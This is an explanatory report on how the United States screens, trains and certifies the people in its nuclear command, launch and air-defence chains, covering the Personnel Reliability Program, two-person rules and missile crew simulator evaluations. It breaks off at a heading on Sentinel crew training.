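# Human oversight of nuclear command and weapons systems: how crews and operators are trained, tested and kept competent

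## What the operators do and why their competence is hard to test

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and communications through which a state orders the use of its nuclear weapons or holds them back. The people include officers who read warning sensors, command centre staff, the national leader's advisers, and launch crews, who receive, check and carry out launch orders. Training has to prepare them to carry out valid orders, refuse invalid ones, and notice when a machine is wrong. Operators of automated air defences, in which computers do much of the work of shooting down aircraft and missiles, do the same job at a faster pace.

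Most of the public record is American. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, counted nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with systems for nuclear command, control and communications. The procedures described here are those of the United States. The US government keeps its strike guidance secret, and many details of what launch crews do come from press reports and former officers.

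### From warning to launch

About 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's authority to use nuclear weapons, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what the operators do, based on documents and interviews with former officials.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large missile's engines almost as soon as it launches. Radars at five sites, from Alaska to Greenland and Britain, can detect an intercontinental missile in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause the same false reading in the other. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, divides the work of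 detecting and assessing an attack into four steps: surveillance (gathering the sensor data), correlation (comparing the data with intelligence), warning (checking that the data are valid, partly by voice calls to the sensor sites) and assessment (judging how likely it is that an attack is under way).

The warning teams work at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, and at Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. They decide how much confidence to place in the sensor data and report that to their commanders, but they have no say over the response. The assessment of an attack on North America is based on the sensor data and the NORAD commander's judgement of whether those data are valid.

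The next stage is a conference to give advice. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that it brings in more and more senior people until, if necessary, the president joins. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre would probably bring the president in at once. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command can only explain the situation and the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement to give the order, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. General Mark Milley, when he was chairman, told Congress that he was in the chain of communication, not the chain of command.

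The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. He can pick a prepared strike option, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, which by some analysts' estimates leaves the president less than ten minutes to think. No rule requires him to decide in that time. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy lets a president ride out an attack and respond with the forces that survive. If the president starts the conversation when no missiles are in the air, the officers who take his call have time to ask why.

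To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card to prove who he is. The command centre turns his choice into an encrypted message, reportedly only about 150 characters long, which carries the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. The staff can send it within a minute. If an attack destroys the fixed command centres, their work passes to aircraft. (Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, have one of the four E-4B command aircraft in the air at all times; the Department of Defense describes one as always ready to take off within minutes, and its account of its own aircraft is the safer one to follow.)

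Each launch crew then opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message. This step, called authentication, checks that the order comes from someone entitled to give it. If the codes match, the two officers of a land-based missile crew, also called missileers, enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the set time. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and neither kind can be recalled once launched.

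The crew may decide only whether the message is genuine, and refuses it if the codes are wrong. Knight-Boyle argues that officers in an underground launch centre cannot judge whether an order is lawful because they do not know why it was given, so they have to trust that their superiors asked. American law obliges every servicemember to disobey an illegal order, but only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to act on that duty. They may have to question an order that has the right codes but no visible reason behind it, though the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

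### Always and never

Two demands conflict throughout this chain. A weapon must always work when it is supposed to, and it must never detonate when it is not. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook. Most measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. A lock that stops a thief can also stop a crew with a valid order and a damaged radio, and a crew drilled to launch in two minutes has little time to question an order.

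Warhead engineers face the same conflict, between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that the weapon performs as designed, while safety concerns how it fails. Safety standards limit the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, before the signals that enable and arm it arrive. In an accident, the limit is one in a million before the enabling signals arrive.

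For land-based missiles, the compromise is a vote. Five crews control a squadron of fifty missiles, and a launch needs the votes of two crews. One crew therefore cannot launch alone, but a valid order can still be carried out if the other three crews refuse or are dead. When the two demands directly conflict, American rules prioritize "never". Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), staff may depart from most safety rules in an emergency, but they may not use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, or hand an American weapon to an allied unit before an order permits the transfer.

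The two-person rule requires that nobody be able to reach a nuclear weapon or carry out a critical step alone. Designers can build the rule into the hardware. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) records that the launch switches of the old Titan II missile were too far apart for one person to work both. The Department of Defense also requires both people to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task, and both must have passed the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), the American screening system. The rule works best when the two people make mistakes independently, which is not the case when two friends share a shortcut or a junior never questions a senior.

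Codes guard against a different danger, a pair or a whole crew acting without orders. Missile and submarine crews need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one before they can arm their weapons. A permissive action link, a lock in or on a weapon system, blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Inside a modern warhead, one of the two main safety switches opens only for a signal pattern that a human must enter, because the weapon is designed not to store it.

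All of these locks hold regardless of what the crew believes or intends, but they protect against a launch only until a genuine order arrives. A matching code confirms who sent the order but does not show whether the warning that led to it was true.

### Air defence, in the loop and on the loop

An automated air defence runs through a similar chain in minutes or seconds. A radar detects an object, and a computer tracks it, classifies it as friendly or hostile, and ranks it against other threats. The system then proposes a target, an operator approves it or lets the machine go ahead, and an interceptor leaves the launcher. An early example is the American SAGE system, which, Cortino and Murphy write, used one of the first computer networks in the late 1950s to connect the centres that controlled anti-aircraft missiles and fighters. The US Army's Patriot is a modern example. Several commanders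 stand between a sensor reading and any action on it in the nuclear chain, but in air defence a few people at a console may have to check the warning, assess it and decide before the object arrives.

Operators control a weapon in one of two ways. With a human in the loop, the weapon acts only after a human approves, so a distracted operator lets a real attacker through. With a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, the weapon acts unless a human stops it, so the machine's mistakes go uncorrected if the operator is distracted. If the computer has classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, the result is friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces.

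Neither label shows how much the human contributes. An operator who approves every target within a second is formally in the loop but may be checking nothing. According to Cortino and Murphy, the United States argued to the United Nations in 2024 that the phrase "human in the loop" obscures the issue, since many weapons in common use already run with minimal human interaction. The American position is firmer on the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher describes a policy against handing that decision to a machine, including artificial intelligence.

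### Three kinds of competence

The jobs along both chains require three abilities that are easy to confuse. The first is carrying out the steps of a procedure correctly, in order and on time, for example decoding a message, comparing codes and turning a key. The second is noticing a problem, such as a satellite warning that no radar confirms or a colleague who has skipped a step. The third is deciding what to do about a problem when the checklist gives no answer.

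A person can have one of these without the others. A missileer with perfect scores on code drills may never have seen a message that was wrong in an unfamiliar way. A warning officer may notice that the data look odd and still report high confidence because a dozen senior people are waiting on the line.

Following a procedure is much easier to test than noticing a problem or deciding what to do, because the right answer is written down beforehand. To test noticing, an examiner has to plant a fault, and people who know they are being tested are likely to look harder than they normally would. Decisions often have no agreed right answer, so the examiner ends up marking the reasoning or how closely the answer matches his own. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that at Strategic Command he would occasionally run a tabletop exercise on a scenario outside all the planning guidance, to get his staff thinking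 about surprise. He wanted them to be able to "react when you didn't get it right", and did not expect anyone to predict the real event. Such an exercise gives practice in deciding, but it is hard to say what would count as a pass.

These abilities weaken in known ways. The vigilance decrement, in which a watcher detects fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, mainly harms noticing. Automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, harms both noticing and deciding. Skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, can affect even a procedure that the crew once knew by heart.

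### No real event to learn from

Unlike surgeons and firefighters, who find out fairly often whether their training worked, nuclear crews almost never face the event they train for. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no missile crew has ever launched one at an enemy. Every measure of readiness is therefore a substitute for performance in war, and nobody can check it against that performance, so a crew that would fail can have the same record as one that would succeed.

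Safety rules also limit how realistic training and testing can be. Under the Department of Defense manual, nobody may train on a real nuclear weapon unless a specific rule allows it, and inspectors certify units mostly on training weapons. Exercises may include real weapons where no rule forbids it. Dumbacher writes that the Air Force may no longer fly training missions with real weapons, since accidents in Spain and Greenland led Congress to restrict the practice. Flight tests use assemblies built to work like a warhead except for the nuclear detonation, and staff check seals, markings and radiation readings to make sure that no live warhead has been included by mistake. These precautions are sensible because accidental or unauthorized detonation must be prevented during training too, but they mean that crews show their readiness to handle real weapons largely on imitations.

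The order in a drill is also an imitation. If the crew knows this, the test leaves out the fear and doubt that may change their behaviour most under a real order. To keep the crew from knowing, examiners would have to put a convincing false launch order into the system.

Running more drills is of limited help in showing that a crew is reliable. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred faultless drills would therefore show, with the same confidence, that a crew's failure rate is below about one in a hundred. Examiners would need about three million faultless drills to show that a crew meets the one-in-a-million limit that applies to a warhead in an accident, and the result would cover only the crew's performance in drills.

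Most real feedback concerns how people judge warnings of attack. The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and each gave some evidence of how people judge a warning when they cannot be sure it is false. That evidence is much more relevant to warning teams and commanders than to launch crews. No real case shows whether a missile crew would carry out a valid order to launch at an enemy.

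## Screening people and removing them from duty

Two-person teams and coded locks work only if most of the people near a nuclear weapon are honest, sober and well. In the US armed forces, commanders check this through the Personnel Reliability Program. The rules for all the services are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints that manual with its own additions.

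Under these rules, a commander decides whether a person is reliable enough for nuclear duty before they start, and must keep reassessing their reliability for as long as they hold the post. The services call the first decision certification, although it concerns character and health more than skill. A candidate needs to show only the potential to become technically proficient.

### Which posts the program covers

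The program divides nuclear posts into critical and controlled ones. People in critical posts handle launch codes and messages, could directly or indirectly cause a launch, or have both access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to misuse it undetected. Missile crews, the pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft and the staff who distribute the codes hold critical posts. Crane operators, who get close to a weapon but lack that knowledge, hold controlled posts, as do many armed guards. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification.

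The manual defines access narrowly, so a visitor does not have it if a certified escort is watching and could spot an unauthorised action. Commanders must keep the number of certified posts to the minimum the mission needs and review the list every year. Generals who fly as emergency action officers on the aircraft that can launch land-based missiles also need certification, at the critical level.

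GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counts 10,603 people certified under the Personnel Reliability Program at the end of 2016. The Air Force had 5,919, the Navy 3,880, the Marine Corps 693 and the Army 111. Another 36,464 people, all in the Air Force's security forces, came under a separate reliability program called Arming and Use of Force. The Air Force had earlier certified its guards under the Personnel Reliability Program too, so a fall in the number certified since then does not mean that fewer people have nuclear duties.

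### Records, interview and decision

The Air Force starts screening people before they leave for nuclear training or a nuclear base. A central office or the person's current commander checks the records and has 60 days from the notice of assignment to decide. The central office can turn down junior candidates without consulting the commander who would have received them. GAO describes this centralisation as part of the response to two 2014 reviews, which found that the reliability programs were too complex and required too much paperwork.

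A critical post requires a background investigation sufficient for a Top Secret clearance, and a controlled post requires one sufficient for Secret. Everyone fills in a new security questionnaire every five years. A specially trained clinician, whom the manual calls the competent medical authority, reads the candidate's medical, dental and mental health records and decides which facts bear on reliability. Air Force personnel also take a drug test within 30 duty days of their first certification, and those in uniform take one every calendar year.

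The commander, acting as certifying official, then reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. He may not conduct the interview as part of a routine welcome briefing. He must be satisfied that the candidate is dependable, alert and emotionally stable, can adapt to emergencies, and has integrity, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. An interview is a weak test of that attitude, because any candidate who wants the job knows the right answer. The requirement may also deter people with doubts, some of whom might be quicker to question a strange order.

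The manual calls for an "overall common sense judgment" and lists nine areas of concern, including debt, crime, alcohol, mental disorder and security violations. For each, it gives facts that should count in the person's favour. Debts from a divorce or a lost job, for example, weigh less than debts from gambling. The commander must reject or remove anyone who has dealt in illegal drugs, has a severe substance use disorder, has lost their security clearance, or has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. He must also do so if he has lost confidence in the person, which leaves him much of his discretion.

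A commander can grant interim certification for a critical post before the background investigation is finished if the person already holds a lower or older clearance. Two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team, because neither has been fully checked.

People in designated command-and-control posts are also subject to random polygraph examinations. These people either have both the authentication codes and the means to transmit an order, prepare codes or targeting materials, or work at points where one person's action could come close to disabling the system. The examinations have what the manual calls counterintelligence scope, meaning they cover matters such as spying and sabotage. They are meant to detect disloyalty and are a poor way to find depression or debt.

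### One officer, two reports

In an invented example, Lieutenant Moore, a certified Air Force missileer, injures her back and sees a civilian doctor. The Air Force requires her to tell the doctor's office before treatment starts that she is in the program. The doctor prescribes an opioid painkiller. Moore must now tell her supervisor, her commander or the unit's program monitor about any outside treatment that may affect her reliability, including treatment by video or phone. Nobody on the base knows about the prescription yet, so she first has to choose whether to report it.

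If someone with nuclear duties reports that she is taking a medication, the base's medical authority decides whether to tell the commander. He might decide that a skin cream is not worth passing on. But if he thinks an opioid could impair her ability to make critical decisions, he must tell the commander at once and before her next nuclear duty. He can describe her condition in general terms to protect her privacy, but he has to give the commander enough information to make an informed decision. The medical authority only advises the commander, who can leave her on duty or take her off it until she finishes the course of medication.

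Some months later her marriage breaks up and she stops sleeping properly. This time there is no prescription and no record, so the commander will learn of it only if she or her crew partner tells someone. Everyone in the program must report signs of unreliability in the others. Colón-Francia and Fortner (2014), in *AF improves its personnel reliability program*, report that the standards apply both on and off duty.

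The commander follows the same procedure for short-term stress as for medication. He asks the medical authority for advice and decides whether to take Moore off nuclear duty until the crisis passes. The manual tells him to treat instability caused by a death, an illness or a marital breakup as less serious if the situation has been resolved. But if anyone suspects suicidal behaviour, he must suspend her until she has had a mental health assessment.

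A suspension initially lasts up to three months, and the commander can extend it in three-month steps to a year. He has to tell Moore and her supervisor the reason. He can bring her back at any time if the cause has gone or no longer affects her reliability. If it still affects her reliability, he must finish removing her from the program (decertification) before the year ends. He has 15 working days to give her his reasons in writing. A more senior reviewing official then examines the case, may ask Moore for her side, and must announce a decision within another 15 working days. If the official agrees with the commander, the removal goes on her permanent record.

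The manual requires a second official to review a commander's decision to remove someone from duty, but not a decision to keep them. The commander who judges whether Moore is fit to serve on a crew may also be short of crews. If he keeps her on duty by mistake, the error might come to light only at an inspection or after something has gone wrong.

Moore's options for contesting a removal depend on her service. William Henderson, a retired federal investigator, compared the procedures on ClearanceJobs in 2025. The Army and the Navy let people submit a written rebuttal, and the Navy also lets its military and civilian staff appeal the reviewing official's decision. The Air Force allows only a request for reconsideration. Moore's request would go to the nuclear policy office at Air Force headquarters, along with recommendations from the two officials who removed her. She would need evidence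 that the cause of her removal no longer existed or no longer mattered, and if she succeeded, she would repeat the initial screening. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a psychological evaluation.

### What removal figures can show

Each service sends the Department of Defense a yearly report giving the number of people certified, removed and reinstated, and the reasons for the removals. The Department of the Navy (2016) tells its units to count each removal once, under the main issue, though it notes that most cases involve more than one. The Air Force ranks the causes in a fixed order, with drugs first, then alcohol, then medical and psychological reasons. An officer who drinks because he is depressed would therefore be counted under alcohol, and the figures would understate the role of depression.

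The department's recommended form for the report also has no line for suspensions or for candidates commanders rejected before certification. If Moore spent eleven months suspended and then returned to her crew, she would not appear among the removals. A service could halve its removal rate by screening more strictly at the start or by using long suspensions instead of removals, without changing how reliable its people were.

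Even a complete count could not show whether the program works. Let *u* be the share of certified people who are in fact unreliable, *d* the share of those whom the program finds and removes, and *f* the share of reliable people whom it removes by mistake. The removal rate *r* is then

*r* = *ud* + (1 − *u*)*f*

Of the four quantities, the service knows only *r*. Suppose it removes 4 per cent of its certified people in a year. That could happen if 4 per cent were unreliable and it caught them all, if 20 per cent were unreliable and it caught one in five, or if everyone was reliable and all the removals were mistakes. Changes over time are also ambiguous, since a falling rate could mean that crews are healthier or that they have become better at hiding problems.

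The lack of disasters does not show that the screening program works. The program is meant to prevent deliberate misuse of a weapon and dangerous mistakes by people who are unfit for duty, but locks, codes and second crew members guard against the same events. A more useful measure would be the share of known problems that were discovered through random drug tests, police records or credit checks and that nobody had reported. A high share would suggest that people were not reporting problems. This measure would still miss any problem that leaves no trace in a test or a record.

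### Do people hide their problems?

The main objection to the program is that it depends on self-reporting but gives people a reason to keep quiet, since anyone who reports a problem may lose the job. If Moore expects to be suspended for admitting that she cannot sleep, she may say nothing, and the commander will have a less fit officer on duty than if he had promised not to suspend her.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), the policy behind the manual, removal from duty is "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action", and it need not reflect badly on a person's fitness for other work. The Department of the Air Force adds that commanders should not use the program to get rid of people simply to avoid risk.

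That answer is correct about discipline, but removal has other consequences that people care about. It stays on the permanent record, and the former missileer has to find other work in the service. According to GAO, the Air Force has introduced incentive pay for some nuclear posts, and an officer who leaves such a post could lose it. Even an officer who fully believes the policy may decide against reporting because of these consequences.

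However, the rules also make it risky to hide a problem. Failure to report one can itself cast doubt on a person's reliability and lead to administrative action. Members of the program also agree to let officials look at their medical, police, employment and credit records. A records check will probably reveal large debts or a drink-driving arrest, so it would be foolish to hide them. The threat of discovery is weakest for insomnia, grief and the early stages of depression, which leave no record unless the person seeks help. That threat may even discourage a person from seeing a doctor, since the visit would create a record.

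One exception in the manual suggests a way to make coming forward easier. Victims of sexual assault can report it confidentially. They must still tell the medical authority about anything that could affect their work, and the medical authority can recommend their suspension to the commander without revealing the assault. Extending this exception to other kinds of distress would probably bring more people forward, but commanders would then have less information for their decisions. Because the manual holds commanders solely accountable for fitness, the exception is unlikely to be extended far.

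Inspections may have made the problem worse. The 2014 reviews found that frequent, intrusive inspections had left nuclear units more concerned with passing them than with whether their people were reliable. GAO reports that inspectors have since moved from auditing records to asking staff what they know and how they would handle a given case. This better tests whether staff understand the procedure, but it still starts from a reported problem, so it cannot show how many people fail to report one.

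### The Energy Department, allied forces and wartime

The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* covers the civilian side of the American nuclear complex, including people who work on nuclear explosives or have access to the most sensitive quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium. It checks people more often than the military does. It recertifies everyone at least once a year, after a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. The department also requires random tests for both drugs and alcohol at least once every 12 months and bans drinking in the eight hours before scheduled work on nuclear explosives.

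The department's employees must tell a doctor or psychologist in the program about any condition that needs medication or treatment, while an Air Force officer may have to start with her commander. Reporting to a clinician might make it easier to report a problem early. But the department resolves any doubt about a person against that person, while the military manual asks for a judgement of the whole case. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must also take them off duty at once. An employee who is unsure whether a problem is serious therefore has a good reason not to mention it, although the yearly medical assessment gives the department a better chance of finding out anyway.

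The two programs also differ on past drug use. The military permanently excludes anyone who has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. The Energy Department accepts people who have taken no hallucinogen for five years and have had no flashbacks from earlier use. Someone who took a hallucinogen once at 18 could admit it at 30 and still work on warheads, but would have to lie to join a missile crew. The stricter rule keeps out some people who might be a risk, but it also favors candidates willing to lie at the first interview.

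The Energy Department can also reduce its dependence on personal reliability by using physical barriers, which work whether or not workers report personal problems. Before adding a new kind of post to the program, a manager must consider whether barriers or other controls could make certification unnecessary, and use them if practicable.

The Department of Defense requires NATO countries whose personnel have access to American nuclear weapons under its cooperation programs to run a national reliability program equivalent to its own. Those personnel do not get access to American command-and-control systems.

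All these procedures require time. The Department of the Navy accepts that following them strictly may be impractical in wartime or in the transition to war, especially in a combat theatre. Commanding officers may then set the paperwork aside, but they must still choose only the people they trust most. They would have to choose when their crews were under more strain, and replacements harder to find, than in peacetime.

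## Training and certifying nuclear crews

After passing screening, an American land-based missile officer takes a course at Vandenberg, a military base on the California coast, and then continues training at one of three missile bases. Training ends when a squadron commander signs a form that lets the officer stand alert, which means working a shift in an underground launch centre. The Air Force publishes the rules for this training.

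### The course at Vandenberg

In an undated welcome packet, the 532d Training Squadron describes its initial course as 100 academic days, about twenty working weeks, with three to twelve students in a class. Study and simulator practice also take up evenings and many weekends. When the packet was written, before Vandenberg became a Space Force base in 2021, the squadron was training about 350 students a year, so the current number may differ. In 2014 it was producing more than 180 missileers a year, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *532nd Training Squadron*.

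A 33rd Fighter Wing description of the course, from 2011 or earlier, divides it into three phases. Students first learn about the missile and its communications in a classroom. They then study the emergency war order (the procedures for receiving and carrying out a launch order). Finally, they practise in a simulator called the Missile Procedures Trainer. The course now also includes crew resource management, training borrowed from aviation that teaches crew members to share work and catch each other's mistakes.

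The school passes on attitudes as well as procedures. In 2014, Air Force investigators looking into exam cheating at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, also visited the school at Vandenberg. Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership* describes a discussion group of 15 trainees, none of whom wanted to be a missileer, though the group was too small to represent a whole year's students. The investigators also found evidence that instructors had led students to expect help on tests at their next base. Students are likely to believe this when they hear it from an instructor.

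### From graduation to the first alert

Graduates go to Malmstrom, to F.E. Warren in Wyoming or to Minot in North Dakota. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Training and Certification* (2025) sets the rules for their training there. It covers crews of the Minuteman III, the current land-based missile. The school does not have to teach every task, so the missile wing, which runs the missiles at each base, teaches the rest, along with local procedures, code handling and the wing's own part in the war plan. New officers tour a launch centre, a missile silo (or a training copy of one) and the posts that direct maintenance and security.

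The squadron commander decides how much simulator practice new officers need before their first alert, and can waive the tours. The commander can therefore give a weak graduate more time, but officers in different squadrons can go on their first alert with quite different amounts of practice.

Each officer then needs certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, a medical examination, a passing grade on an evaluation, and permission to handle codes. The officer must also brief a squadron commander or his operations chief on emergency action procedures, the steps for responding to orders from higher command. The briefing covers how to execute and terminate an order, how to handle the control documents, and how the unit assigns targets. The commander or operations chief then decides whether the officer knows enough. The briefing shows whether someone can explain a procedure, which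 a timed drill may not. However, two officers may give it together, so a weaker one could rely on a stronger partner.

In Air Force usage, an officer earns a "qualification" through an evaluation and a "certification" in other ways. Both count toward the final decision to let the officer work unsupervised. An unsupervised officer still works with a partner. A crew commander normally needs 12 months as a fully qualified crew member, so a new officer's partner usually has at least a year's experience.

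### Simulator practice

Crew members must spend at least 16 hours in the simulator every quarter, under a memorandum of 2 December 2025 that is valid for a year at most. The rules of December 2023 required 12 hours and had replaced a requirement for two training sessions a month. Sessions last two to four hours, and crews may not do two in a day or fit a quarter's training into one week. Anyone who misses the minimum may not stand alert unless the squadron commander waives it.

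At least eight of the 16 hours must follow standard scripts, written with help from the squadrons and their intelligence staff. Each squadron may write its own scripts for the rest, to work on a particular crew's weaknesses. A scenario should cover planning, emergency messages, equipment emergencies and nuclear safety. Crews may face a fire, an overheating launch centre, a nearby nuclear detonation or the electromagnetic pulse from one. The simulator cannot produce smoke or heat, so the instructor describes them or reads a description from a card.

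The instructor starts a standard session by discussing the ideas the crew is about to practise. The crew then plans its shift, works through the scenario, and reviews its own mistakes before hearing the instructor's view. The opening discussion probably helps people learn, but they also find out roughly what to look for, so standard sessions are better practice in responding to a fault than in noticing one.

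Simulators have to be physically separate from the real system. Data may pass from the real equipment to the simulator for use in scenarios, but never the other way. Units label training documents and store them away from the real ones. These precautions reduce the risk that someone will mistake a practice order for a real one. The command retests each simulator every year, because crews would learn the wrong habits from one that no longer matches the launch centre.

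### The certifying evaluation

After the initial course, officers take their first evaluation in the simulator, given by either instructors at Vandenberg or evaluators at the missile base. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Standardization and Evaluation* (2024) requires this evaluation to be announced in advance and to include at least six specified types of event. It also allows the missile base to retest some graduates beside a certified crew commander. This is a useful check on the school, which may have graded its own students.

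The crew first receives the status of its missiles and an intelligence scenario, and plans its work. In the simulator, at least one evaluator is present for each person being tested. The evaluators play everyone outside the launch centre and may not prompt or correct the crew. If the crew gives another launch centre a wrong instruction that the crew has the authority to give, the evaluators carry it out. The crew must then deal with the consequences, as it would on a real alert.

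Three other rules make the test fairer but less like a real emergency. A script may present no more than three problems at once. Evaluators may not introduce an unrelated problem during the critical steps of certain timed tasks. They also may not "mask" a fault, which means using one indication to make another almost undetectable. Without these rules, an evaluator might not know whether a crew failed because it was poor or because the scenario was impossible. But an electrical fire in a real launch centre could easily hide a communications fault, and a crew that passes the test may still be poor at finding hidden faults.

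Evaluators grade each area of performance as Q (qualified), Q- or U (unqualified). The most serious errors, which earn a U, include failing to take all the "commit" actions that a war order requires and following the wrong procedure in response to an emergency action message, the coded message that can carry a launch order. A crew can also earn a U for failing to analyse a problem or use its checklists. If it uses the right checklist but adds or skips steps, it may get a Q-. A crew that reaches the right result without opening the checklist could therefore get a lower grade than one that opens it and makes a small mistake. These definitions come from a June 2024 memorandum that was valid for a year at most, so the current wording may differ.

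The overall grade runs from 1 to 3. Officers who get a 3 may not stand alert until they have retrained and passed another evaluation. If only one member of a crew fails, only that officer has to repeat the evaluation. A pass lasts at most 18 months, and crews also take regular written exams.

The evaluators are experienced crew commanders who also work as instructors, and they should not test people for whom they were the main instructor. More senior evaluators observe and grade them in turn. An evaluator fails for passing a performance that deserved a U, or for giving a U to one that met the standard. These checks limit favouritism, although evaluators still judge colleagues who may share their base and career.

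### Checklists or understanding

Training designers have to divide time between fixed checklists and unfamiliar faults. Drilling checklists makes crews fast and uniform. Speed matters because a crew with a launch order has no time to work out a procedure from first principles. Uniformity lets the Air Force pair any two officers, and each can see at once when the other skips a step. But some faults fit no checklist, or seem to fit the wrong one, and a crew trained only on checklists may respond to them quickly and confidently with the wrong action.

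Practice on unfamiliar faults teaches crews how the system works, so they can reason about problems that written procedures don't cover. It takes more of the instructors' time and is harder to grade. There is also a risk that officers used to improvising will work around a safeguard. The Air Force deliberately limits what crews learn about the weak points of the system they operate. Anyone with access to its studies of unauthorised launches may not serve on a two-person team that controls an assembled nuclear weapon.

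American missile crews favour checklists. Scripts list the response that the instructor should expect, and evaluators mark crews down for adding steps. Air Force Global Strike Command says scenarios should be realistic, but that realism matters less than teaching concepts and procedures properly. It also tells units to avoid "what if" questions when asking for clarification of the rules. That is sensible for an office that has to answer every request in writing, but officers then have to take such questions elsewhere.

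Crews prepare for emergencies that fall outside the manuals mainly by discussing them. Squadrons choose at least one topic a month, and crews talk through what they would do and what they would do first. The command also encourages, but does not require, classroom discussion of why the weapon system and its procedures work as they do. These discussions are inexpensive and safe, but they give crews no practice in noticing an emergency.

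The emphasis on checklists makes sense for launch orders, where the right response is set in advance and improvising would be dangerous, but less sense for faulty equipment and misleading displays. Squadrons write the scripts for some simulator hours and could use that time for ungraded practice with hidden faults. If half the crews did this for a year, the Air Force could then give every crew the same new fault and see whether the practice had helped.

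### Crews in the air, at sea and at warning centres

Some crews can launch Minuteman missiles from an aircraft if the underground centres are destroyed. Under Air Force Global Strike Command's *Airborne Launch Control System (ALCS) Crew Training and Certification* (2023), they need the same kinds of approval as crews on the ground, plus a flight physical, altitude-chamber training and a water survival course. Their squadron commander may let a student start training before completing these three extra requirements, but may not waive reliability screening, code certification or the briefing on emergency procedures.

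American, British and French ballistic-missile submarines each have two crews that take turns at sea. The crew ashore can train in simulators without standing watch, whereas missileers have to fit simulator hours around alerts. But submariners spend long periods away from their boat, and skills that simulators do not cover may decay. New American submariners also have to qualify on board by showing that they know the boat's main systems, including many they will not operate, which gives them a broader understanding than checklists for one post would.

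Bomber crews can practise most of their job in the aircraft they would fly in war, since American nuclear bombers also carry conventional weapons. They get much more practice flying than handling nuclear weapons, because they are no longer allowed to train in the air with real ones.

In the 1990s, Vandenberg's 533rd Training Squadron also taught space surveillance and missile warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Command’s New Way of Training*. The squadron now belongs to STARCOM, the Space Force's training command. STARCOM's *533d Training Squadron* lists a 75-day course for enlisted personnel on the basics of space operations, warfighting and threats. After such a general course, warning staff probably learn most of their specific job at the warning centre, so the quality of their training would depend on how much time experienced colleagues have to teach them.

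Command posts have their own training. In the missile fields, some launch crews also direct other launch centres. Before doing this unsupervised, officers learn the reporting rules and the extra equipment, and spend at least one simulator session solely on command-post tasks. The squadron must also judge them mature enough to direct other crews, and the commander interviews them about what he expects. He can waive much of this training, and could do so when crews are short.

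### Maintainers at F.E. Warren

Training missile maintainers involves a similar choice between speed and completeness. *90th Missile Maintenance Squadron Implements New Training Program* (Temple, 2026) reports that newly assigned maintainers at F.E. Warren could take up to two and a half years to become fully certified, and could not work in the missile field until then. The squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Hampton, said that "no missile maintainer joined to stay on base". Someone who left after a four-year enlistment might have spent more than half of it there.

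Over the past year the squadron has developed a scheme under which maintainers start field work and are certified for individual tasks earlier. They still take a series of courses, ending with an intensive one on the missile's electrical and mechanical equipment. A class graduated from that course on 10 April 2026. Maintainers now complete any tasks left over from it through on-the-job training.

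The old system was slow. It also did not guarantee complete teams, because maintainers held different certifications that limited who could work together. The new scheme aims to make their skills more consistent so that the squadron can send out more teams. However, a maintainer certified for only some tasks cannot act as the second person under the two-person rule for the others, so the squadron has to match each team to its job.

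Hampton hopes other missile maintenance units will adopt the scheme. So far, the arguments for it are shorter waiting times and more field experience, which are good reasons to try it. To show that faster certification has not lowered standards, the squadron would also have to compare mistakes and repeat repairs before and after the change.

### Training crews for Sentinel

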